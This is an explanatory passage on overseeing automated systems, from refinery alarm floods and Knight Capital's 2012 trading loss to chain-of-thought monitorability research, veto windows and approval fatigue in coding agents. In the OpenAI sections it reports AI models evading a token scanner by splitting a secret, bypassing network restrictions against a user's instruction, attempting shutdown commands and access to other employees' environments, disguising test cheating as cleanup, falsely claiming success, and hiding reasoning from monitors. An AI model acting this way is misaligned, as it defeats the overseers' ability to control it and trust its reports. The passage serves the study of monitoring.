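*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the IChemE Safety Centre, a group within Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, collects the main targets. An alarm should indicate a problem that requires the operator to act. In normal running, each operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes, because it takes roughly that long to assess the problem, correct it and see the process recover. An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in flood. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

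If the distributor's system made all its decisions in one hour of the night, 109 alerts would arrive at a rate of about 18 every ten minutes. That is a flood by the refinery standard, and the operator would have time to review only 12 of them in that hour. The Safety Centre warns that its targets suit large plants with central control rooms and that other industries should adjust them. Even one alert every ten minutes may be too many for a distributor, because a suspicious transfer needs an investigation, while a high-temperature alarm often has one known response.

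Process plants address this with a review called alarm rationalisation. Engineers and operators justify, change or remove each alarm, often starting with those that sound most frequently for no good reason. They can check a proposed change against the past month or year of alarms to see how many would have sounded. They also look for cases where a cause and its effects trigger separate alarms of similar priority. At the distributor, one closed road could trigger separate alerts for six late trucks, two warehouses low on stock and 40 hospital orders. A single alert about the road would be more useful.

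Removing an alarm is risky because it may turn out to matter. But the Safety Centre's guidance is firm that operators who get too many alarms stop believing them. An alarm that operators have learned to ignore gives little more protection than a removed one, and it makes other alarms harder to spot.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, had early and accurate warnings on 1 August 2012, but nobody had set them up as alarms. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported these findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

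Knight's automated router split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to the market. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares bought and stopped when the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

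In July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. The flag now started the new function on those seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth.

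The first signs came at about 8:01 that morning, when one of Knight's systems began sending staff automated emails that mentioned the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on the emails, which Knight had not designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read when they came in.

When trading began, the eighth server started sending child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this to the router. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight's monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alerts, could not stop orders, and ran late when volumes were high. The account also mixed positions from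 several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large position was coming from.

Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made the problem worse. The new code had kept those servers from running Power Peg, and without it, orders with the flag activated the old function there too. Removing the code would have been sensible if it had caused the problem, as its timing suggested.

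In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, involving 397 million shares. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

Knight had a fixed limit on the price of each order, but it did not cover these orders, which had come in before the market opened. The main problem, though, was the number of orders. The SEC points out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. For a customer's order of 1,000 shares, this check would raise an alert at the 1,001st share. It would have worked whatever the cause, and operators would not have needed to understand Power Peg to use it.

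The emails are harder to judge. The SEC says that treating them as part of Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. But a large firm's computers send many error messages, and turning them all into alarms would produce too many for staff to check. Knight would have needed a way to pick out the unusual ones. An error that names a function the firm abandoned nine years earlier should be rare enough to justify alerting someone.

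The clearest failure was that staff left the router connected to the market while they looked for the cause, even though they could see for most of those 45 minutes that something was badly wrong. They needed a correct diagnosis to repair the router, but not to disconnect it. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight had also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not examine whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty and described the case as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

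### Watching whole sequences at OpenAI

Unlike Knight's router, which rapidly repeated one mistake, an AI agent can vary its approach until something works. This makes it harder to catch with a rule about single actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in an internal model that works on one task for very long periods.

In one case, the model was supposed to solve a problem but tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them only when its program ran, so that the complete string never appeared in one place. The scanner applied a fixed rule that neither fragment broke. The model had stated what it was doing to the user and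 in its written reasoning, but the scanner checked only for tokens.

In another test, the model persisted where earlier models had given up. Its user told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the test's instructions called for posting them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the restrictions on its internet access, then posted the results on GitHub.

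A monitor that keeps a record of blocked attempts has a much better chance of stopping a persistent agent than a filter that evaluates each attempt separately. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent. An agent that tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), but the filter is almost certain to block at least one of the ten, and the monitor can use that record to stop the agent. The advantage shrinks if the agent finds a blind spot on its first try.

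OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it grows, looking for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. This leaves the decision to someone who wants the task finished, and Mitchell and colleagues consider such a person poorly placed to supervise.

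OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. Another was an attempt to get into other employees' computing environments. It is debatable whether these were low severity, since the shutdown command did no damage only because it timed out.

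OpenAI did not publish a true positive rate, a true negative rate or the number of replays. It acknowledged that the replays could not recreate the original conditions exactly and that the model might behave differently each time. It described the first version as deliberately conservative and said it was still reducing unnecessary interruptions, so there were evidently some false alarms. The company reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It published this nine days after the Hugging Face break-in began and did not mention it.

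SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reported that an earlier OpenAI monitor, which watches coding agents inside the company, had covered tens of millions of sequences in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. The monitor checked actions after they had happened, although faster versions might eventually check them beforehand.

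These alert counts don't measure how much the monitor missed. At most about one sequence in 10,000 led to a moderate alert, far below the 2% of sessions in which *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of each behaviour. Differences in the agents and in what counts as severe may explain most of the gap, but a low true positive rate would also produce one. OpenAI's best evidence against a low rate is that the monitor flagged every incident employees had reported separately. But employees only report incidents they notice, and the ones they miss may also be hard for a monitor to catch.

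A published test would narrow the uncertainty, but it would have to be fairly large. If a monitor flagged 19 of 20 harmful replays, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate would run from about 75% to nearly 100%. If it flagged 190 of 200, the interval would run from about 91% to 98%.

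## Reading a system's reasoning

OpenAI's newer monitors check what an agent writes as well as what it does. A reasoning model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working, before it answers or acts. At 02:01, the agent at the hospital-supply distributor might write: "Warehouse A can spare 1,500 units. Move them, then cancel the delivery due at A, which frees budget for products just below target." An operator who reads this at 02:05 knows about the cancellation 25 minutes before it happens and almost three hours before the trucks leave. The agent's actions could not have revealed the cancellation that early, because the transfer looks the same under every plan.

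A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model itself has written. The model can therefore write down a figure and use it in later steps. Developers train reasoning models to write long notes of this kind and mostly reward the final answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares these notes to private thought, which nobody punishes. As a result, the notes may include things that the model would lose reward for putting in its answer.

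### Why the text may reveal a plan

Some tasks require a language model to write down intermediate results. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Within one pass, results can move up the stack but not back down. To use a late result in an early layer, the model has to write it as a token and read it on the next pass. If a model can complete at most 50 dependent steps in one pass, a plan that takes 200 such steps requires it to write intermediate results into the text at least three times. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls this the necessity to think out loud.

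Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, usually in ordinary language because they learned from human text. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. Thinking out loud helps monitors, but nothing forces a model to keep doing it, so further training could weaken the habit.

The text is not a full record of the computation. Much of the calculation happens inside the network and is never written down, and a model may write out only the harmless part of its reasoning. Short plans are the hardest to catch by reading the text. The distributor's agent could decide to cancel one delivery with almost no reasoning, whereas choosing which of 300 deliveries to cancel while keeping every hospital above its minimum would probably fill pages. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks probably require difficult reasoning, but they treat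 the question as open.

### Faithful text and useful text

A chain of thought is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a given property of a system's behaviour from the information it can access. A chain of thought can have either quality without the other.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication and skips the step 2 × 2 = 4. The omission means its text is not completely faithful, but a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. Conversely, a faithful explanation in French is useless to a monitor that reads only English.

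Tests of faithfulness have given poor results. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic put hints in test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Failing to mention a hint is only a rough measure of unfaithfulness, though. Exame also reports a later finding by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, other measures rated more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations as faithful.

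The usefulness of a system's written reasoning depends on what the operator wants to predict. Suppose the distributor's agent writes "storm on Thursday, so move 1,500 units and cancel the delivery to A", although the stock score was the deciding factor. The text is wrong about the agent's intent but right about the next step in its plan. The operator can rely on it to predict whether the delivery will arrive, but not what the agent will do if the storm misses, because that depends on the real reason.

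### Three ways to test a monitor

Measuring monitorability requires cases in which the right answer is already known. Guan, Wang and colleagues built 13 evaluations of three types to supply such cases for *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

Intervention evaluations change one thing in the model's input and ask the monitor whether the change affected the answer. For example, researchers might add a line to a multiple-choice question saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. Suppose the model picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the D answers. Nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused, so the monitor gets the full sensitivity score if it flags at least 71% of the D answers.

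This rule is lenient. If the model followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guessed, it would also pick D 85% of the time, but the hint would cause 94% of those answers. Other interventions, such as adding a patient's own opinion to a request for a diagnosis, are closer to ordinary use.

Process evaluations use problems with only a few known solutions. In one physics question, the model must calculate the speed of a particle called a muon from the distance it travelled and its average lifetime. Experts listed three combinations of theorems that lead to the answer. A model that answers correctly has almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to identify which one from the text. These tests measure only the true positive rate, because a model with a wrong answer may have used the right theorem and made an arithmetic error.

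In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor predicts something that researchers can check in the result. In one, a model gets a programming task with tests that no honest solution should be able to pass. If the tests pass, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should have detected the cheating.

The distributor could build its own versions of two of these. Engineers could replay the night with and without the storm forecast, then ask a monitor that reads only the reasoning whether the forecast affected the transfer. They could also replay nights when the system's plan left a warehouse short and nights when it didn't, and check whether the monitor predicts the shortages.

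### A score that ignores how common misbehaviour is

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate. A monitor that flags 80% of bad cases and passes 95% of good ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that flips a coin scores 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. One that flags everything or nothing scores 0, because one of its rates is perfect but the other is zero.

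Accuracy would be a poor substitute. If 10 of 10,000 decisions are bad, a monitor that never raises an alert is right 99.9% of the time. Accuracy would also make models hard to compare, because it would change with how often a model misbehaves, even if the model's reasoning were no easier to read. The product of the two rates avoids this because neither rate depends on how many cases are bad.

For the same reason, an operator can't tell from the score how many alerts to expect. On those 10,000 decisions, the monitor above would raise about 500 false alerts. A monitor with the two rates swapped would also score 0.76 but raise about 2,000. A company choosing between them should ask for both rates.

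### What a monitor gains from reading

Guan and colleagues gave some monitors only a model's actions (its tool calls, the tools' responses and its final answer), some only its chain of thought, and others everything. Monitors given only actions did poorly. Those given only the chain of thought did much better, and those given everything generally did best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a partial exception, because its reasoning was less informative than that of any other model tested and its actions were relatively easy to monitor.

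Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The researchers therefore suggest using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. This can match most of a larger model's ability while producing text that reveals more, but it takes more computing power, and the answer may arrive later. They call these drawbacks a monitorability tax. For the distributor, an extra minute of reasoning at 02:00 would matter little if the trucks leave at 05:00.

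Follow-up questions also improved detection, especially when the original reasoning was short. After the model had answered, the researchers asked it something like "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the reasoning that the model wrote before replying. Giving the monitor only the reply helped less, which suggests that models disclosed more in their reasoning than in their replies. These models still had their original reasoning in context, unlike an agent asked the next morning.

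Monitors had the most trouble with a set of tasks called Flaky-tools. The model might have to answer a question about a chart that the researchers had removed, or browse the web with tools that always failed. It misbehaved if it claimed to have done the task or did not admit that the task was impossible. A false claim of success takes no planning, so the chain of thought might contain no sign of it, and the researchers found cases that their monitors could not detect. Monitors also did very badly on a set called Scruples, which tests whether a model's moral judgement shifts to agree with the user.

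An agent at the distributor that reported "delivery confirmed" without contacting the supplier would be a Flaky-tools case. Reading more of its reasoning would probably not help, but the supplier's own records would immediately show whether the report was true.

A company that buys its agent may also be unable to read the agent's full reasoning. Guan and colleagues left Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 series out of their comparison because customers could obtain only summaries of the models' reasoning. A summary may omit the one sentence about the cancelled delivery, so a monitor's test results on full reasoning don't carry over to summaries.

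### Weak points in the evaluations

OpenAI released most of the datasets in April 2026, and outsiders have started to use them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, compares the Beam model with GLM-5.3-Flash, another language model of similar size, and finds that the two perform equally well on the process tasks.

Independent researchers who worked with the released tests found that some of the "impossible" programming tasks can be solved. The tests set the maximum length of a solution by dividing the length of a working program by some factor, which assumes that the program was already compact. In one task, a program of 1,317 characters produced a limit of 96, and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93. The evaluation would record this solution as cheating and penalize a monitor that correctly found no cheating. Very strict limits are also a problem, because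 a model may reasonably assume that a limit of 20 characters is a typo and correct it.

The same critics found that hints often fail to change a model's answers. For three versions of one DeepSeek model, the effect was clear enough to use in only 3–5% of the questions in a mathematics set. The usable questions vary by model, so two models' scores may come from different tests. The critics also pointed out that mentioning a hint or a theorem is very different from revealing a harmful plan, and that only the outcome-property tests directly measure the detection of misbehaviour.

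Guan and colleagues have corrected a fault in their original method. A hint with no real effect will appear to have a positive one about half the time because of random variation, and the original method kept all of those cases. The new method collects 30 answers with the hint and 30 without, uses 60% of each set to decide whether the effect is real, and calculates the score from the rest. When they applied it to one training run, they found that an apparent fall in monitorability was noise.

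Another limitation of the original paper is that OpenAI's models did all the monitoring. These monitors may interpret text from related models more easily, which would inflate the results for OpenAI's models.

### GPT-6 Astra

In the 2025 tests, OpenAI found most leading models fairly easy to monitor. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with the company's most capable model at the time, reports a substantial decrease in monitorability.

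| What the monitor sees | Result with earlier models | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Weakest | Higher monitorability |
| Reasoning only | Much better than actions only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Both | Generally best | Lower at most lengths of output |

Most of the decrease came from shorter reasoning, which often omitted the evidence the monitor needed. In some cases Astra wrote almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when both models wrote long reasoning of similar length. It remained in a few tests, including one where a patient's opinion influenced Astra's diagnoses but its text gave what looked like an independent medical reason. In some programming tasks, Astra described a way of cheating the tests as ordinary code cleanup, while the older model more openly described getting around the limit.

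The improvement for monitors that see only actions is less reassuring than it looks. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored as more monitorable because it hid them more clumsily.

Astra can also do considerably more without writing any reasoning. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Although OpenAI doesn't currently plan to offer customers a setting without reasoning, the result weakens the argument that models have to write out their reasoning to make complex plans, because a model may now be able to make a plan without notes that would once have taken several pages of them.

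Researchers also measure controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase. High controllability is a bad sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it for a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI published a paper titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Six months later, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time when its reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%.

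Models can sometimes reason without showing it, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra evades reasoning monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to company documentation quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

OpenAI stresses that its most worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In replays of 54,218 internal programming tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. This is encouraging, but the monitor would also flag fewer actions if Astra were harder to monitor. Being harder to monitor probably makes little difference for actions as visible as deleting a user's data.

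Reading a system's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame reports a simulated security test by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records of GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The documentation does not give the number of records or explain the result. A persuasive justification may have led the monitor to dismiss violations it would otherwise have flagged, and AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

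That result conflicts with Guan and colleagues' finding that monitors generally do best when given everything. Until someone explains the conflict, a cautious design would have one monitor judge the actions alone and another judge the actions with the reasoning, and raise an alert if either finds something suspicious. The distributor would get more false alarms, but a convincing paragraph about the storm could not cancel an alert about the projected shortage.

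### How training changes the text

Training can make a system's reasoning less informative if the reward for the text conflicts with the reward for the result. Suppose a vendor rewards the distributor's agent for a high stock score but penalises any reasoning that mentions the score. The agent can earn the reward and avoid the penalty by pursuing the score without mentioning it. A rule requiring short sentences would do less harm, because the agent could still describe the same plan.

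Guan and colleagues tested deliberate pressure of this kind on a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. When they rewarded it for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, its monitorability fell sharply, mostly because it wrote far less. When they penalised it for mentioning three specific topics, only one of the 13 evaluations showed a decline, so a company that ran just a few of them could easily have missed it.

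Most developers would not apply such pressure on purpose, so the effect of ordinary training matters more. Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs. It rose at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of one run. They concluded at the time that this training did not materially reduce monitorability, but noted that two runs were little evidence. The abstract of *Monitoring Monitorability* on the ICML website does not include that conclusion.

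By contrast, Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly, and in September it was still investigating why controllability rose.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined several stages of training. Models became more capable without written reasoning as their initial training made them better at predicting text, and after some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

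OpenAI's November study measured two imperfect substitutes for monitorability rather than monitorability itself. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction the model had to follow and the evaluation used. An increase in controllability is therefore a reason to retest a model's monitorability, but it does not prove that monitorability has fallen.

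These changes happen at the vendor, where the distributor cannot see them. A monitor that worked with last year's model may have much less reasoning to read in this year's. The distributor can still ask for monitorability results with every new version and rerun its own replays before that version makes live decisions.

### Plans inside a network

When the text is missing or unreliable, researchers can examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. These are harder to read than text because nobody labels them. One common method is to train a probe, a small program that learns to predict a chosen fact from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

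Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) did both in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their network had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner may make the puzzle impossible, and good play requires looking ahead. Nobody had programmed the network to search through future moves.

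The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions mapped the route the network was going to take. The map became more accurate when the network had extra time to compute before its first move. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different route, the network often followed that route. This is good evidence that the network used an internal plan and that people could read it before the network moved.

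The result matters for the distributor because learned stock controllers are also trained by trial and error and write no text. But Sokoban has a small board, exact rules and few possible moves. The researchers also chose a network whose design suits planning and decided in advance what to look for. An inventory controller that outputs tonight's order in a single calculation may contain no comparable map.

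Anthropic found shorter-range planning in a language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations already represented possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

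The experiment shows that a model can choose an endpoint first and then write towards it, even though it produces one token at a time. But it covers only a single line of verse, and the researchers could recognise the plan because they knew the line had to rhyme. They reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Tracing even a short prompt could take a person hours, which is too slow for an operator overseeing 20,000 decisions a night.

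Korbak and colleagues judged in 2025 that interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, needed further breakthroughs before it could be used to oversee agents reliably. Simple probes are already in use, though. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a monitoring system in which probes first check a model's internal activity for patterns. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and an investigative agent can read the full record. OpenAI's published results are for the whole monitoring system, so they don't show how much the probes contribute. A probe that flags suspicious activity also gives operators much less information than an account of what the system will do next.

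The distributor's engineers could train a probe on a year of the controller's activations to predict whether it will cancel a delivery within the next 24 hours, using actual cancellations as labels. They could then alter the activations in a simulator to check that the controller uses the information the probe detects. They would need access to the network's internals, which a vendor may refuse, and data from enough past storms to test the probe in bad weather. They would also have to recheck the probe whenever the vendor retrained the network, because retraining may change where the network represents that information.

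### Reading a solver

A solver doesn't produce written reasoning either, but its plan is much easier to examine. Besides the schedule, engineers can read its cost formula (the objective) and its binding constraints, which are the limits the schedule has reached that keep the cost from falling further. Together, these can explain decisions that the schedule alone cannot.

An engineer can find out why the solver moved 1,500 units by calculating how the transfer changes each term of the objective, with and without the storm in the forecast. Suppose freight costs $6 a unit and the objective includes a $40 penalty for each unit short.

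| Term | Storm in the forecast | Storm removed |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shortages avoided | 600 units × $40 = $24,000 | 100 units × $40 = $4,000 |
| Freight | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Net saving from the transfer | $15,000 | −$5,000 |

The transfer saves more than it costs only because of the storm. If the designers had put the stock score into the formula, for example as a credit of $50 for each product above its target, the score would appear as another row and the engineer could see exactly how much of the saving came from it. With a neural network, the engineer would need replays or probes to find this out, and the answer would be less certain.

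The binding constraints explain why the solver moved only 1,500 units. Six trucks were available and each carries 250 units, so the number of trucks is binding. Transfers above 2,000 units need approval, but the plan is 500 units below that limit, so the rule is not binding and raising the limit would not change the plan.

A solver can also report a shadow price, which is how much the total cost would fall if a binding constraint were slightly looser. This helps the operator predict some of what the system would do if circumstances changed. Here, each additional unit moved would cost $6 in freight and avoid 0.4 units of expected shortage, worth $16, for a saving of $10. A seventh truck could therefore save up to $2,500. If one becomes free at 03:00 for $800, the operator can predict that the solver will probably use it.

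Shadow prices are exact only for small changes in problems where every quantity can vary smoothly. Trucks come in whole numbers, so the engineer should check the prediction by running the solver again with seven trucks. When an AI agent calls the solver, the engineer still has to find out why the agent chose those inputs and limits.

Some of a solver's choices are arbitrary. To save time, companies often let a solver stop once it has proved that its schedule is within, say, 1% of the lowest possible cost. If the schedule costs $2 million, that tolerance is $20,000, which is more than the transfer saves, so the solver could have stopped at a schedule with or without it. An engineer can check by forbidding the transfer, running the solver again with a much tighter tolerance and comparing the totals. If they differ by only a few hundred dollars, the operator can cancel the transfer before the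 trucks leave at almost no extra cost.

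## Approving plans and vetoing decisions

An operator who learns at 02:10 that the 1,500-unit transfer saves almost nothing can cancel it only if it has not yet taken effect. How much time the operator has depends on whether they must consent to the decision first, can veto it, are told afterwards or are not told.

Engineers have classified automation in a similar way for decades. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and set out a scale of ten levels of automation. At levels 1 to 4, a person decides what to do, with increasing help from a computer. From level 5 upwards, the computer selects the action and carries it out, and the levels differ in what the person is told and when.

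| Position of the person | Level | When the decision takes effect | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consenting first | 5 | After the person approves it | Nothing happens |
| Able to veto | 6 | When the veto window closes | The decision goes ahead |
| Told afterwards | 7 | Immediately | The decision stands |
| Not told | 8 to 10 | Immediately | The decision stands, and the person may never hear of it |

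At level 8 the person can still find out by asking. At levels 9 and 10 the computer decides whether to tell anyone.

Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the scale's descriptions more seriously than expected. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The levels are still useful for establishing who has to act and by when.

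The last column of the table matters most at night. If the distributor's operator is asleep, a system that needs consent does nothing, so a hospital may run short if its delivery was awaiting approval. A system that allows a veto carries out every decision it announced, including the bad ones.

Being told about a decision afterwards sometimes gives an operator more control than a veto does. If the system places an order for 4,000 units at 02:00 and the supplier accepts free cancellations until 06:00, an operator who hears about the order at 02:01 has almost four hours to undo it. An operator with a five-minute veto over the same order, and no right to cancel afterwards, has only those five minutes to stop it.

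### How long a veto window has to be

A veto is useful only if the operator can finish using it before the decision takes effect:

*time to notice* + *time to understand* + *time to act* < *veto window*

If the system announces the transfer at 02:04 and the trucks leave at 05:00, the window is 176 minutes, which is long enough for the operator who needed up to 135 minutes to respond to an alert about this transfer.

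A veto window can be too short even if it is longer than the operator's average response time. Suppose an operator checks for announcements every two hours, then needs 45 minutes to understand one and 15 to stop the announced action. If announcements arrive at random times, they wait an hour on average to be seen, so the average response takes 120 minutes. With a 150-minute window, the operator will still miss the deadline whenever an announcement waits more than 90 minutes, which happens a quarter of the time.

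Simultaneous announcements make this worse. If five decisions with 176-minute veto windows are announced together and the operator needs 45 minutes to deal with each, the operator finishes the fourth after 180 minutes. The last two decisions therefore take effect before the operator can veto them, even though 176 minutes is plenty of time for one decision.

A company can lengthen the veto window, but it can also reduce the time an operator needs to notice, understand and cancel a decision. Operators notice a phone call sooner than an email. They understand an announcement faster when it gives the stock left in each warehouse than when it lists only the transfer. Cancelling the trucks with a button is faster than calling the warehouse, provided somebody has tested the button.

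In the original wording of level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time" to stop the action. A widely copied version that Sheridan published with two colleagues in 2000 allows only a "restricted time to veto". Many systems could satisfy the later wording with a veto window too short for anyone to use.

### Forty-two shifts a day

Suppose the distributor's system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs two minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all takes about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts. If the decisions all arrive within one hour at night, the company needs about 333 people working during that hour.

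One operator can review 240 of the 10,000 decisions in a shift, or 2.4%. An operator who has to clear all of them has less than three seconds for each.

Switching from consent to veto does not reduce this work, because an operator has to look at a decision to know whether to veto it. The only change is that the 9,760 decisions nobody has read take effect instead of waiting for consent, and the company may record them as decisions that a person had the chance to stop.

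Reviewing a random sample doesn't help much either. If 10 of the 10,000 daily decisions are bad, a perfectly attentive operator who reviews 240 a day at random will find about one bad decision every four days, while about 41 others go through. The company has to either choose which decisions the operator sees or find a way to review many at once.

### What a 97% approval rate means

The best recent data on how people handle a stream of requests comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and warned that approval fatigue makes people less attentive.

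A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are inattentive. If 3% of requests should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, and so does one who refuses 3% at random. To tell them apart, someone has to include requests whose right answer is already known.

A research vendor working for Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text on the screen had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check that uses a language model to judge each action blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

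The testers added very little to the automated check, catching only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That pattern fits approval fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than someone whose company's database was at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care.

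Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default for most individual and team customers. The comparison with the testers doesn't include how many harmless commands the check would have blocked. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those that used the automated check. This supports the company's case, but a language model graded the sessions, and flagged sessions may not be typical of either group.

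The same users approve plans much less readily, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents. Some of the rejected plans were presumably harmless and just not what the user wanted. Even so, the figure suggests that people who approve commands with little scrutiny will still read and refuse something if it comes at the right moment. Users see a plan before the work begins, when they are thinking about the task and a refusal wastes little, whereas a permission request interrupts them halfway through.

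Users may also switch off approval requests if the agent asks too often. In June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had rules that let the agent run any or nearly any shell command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

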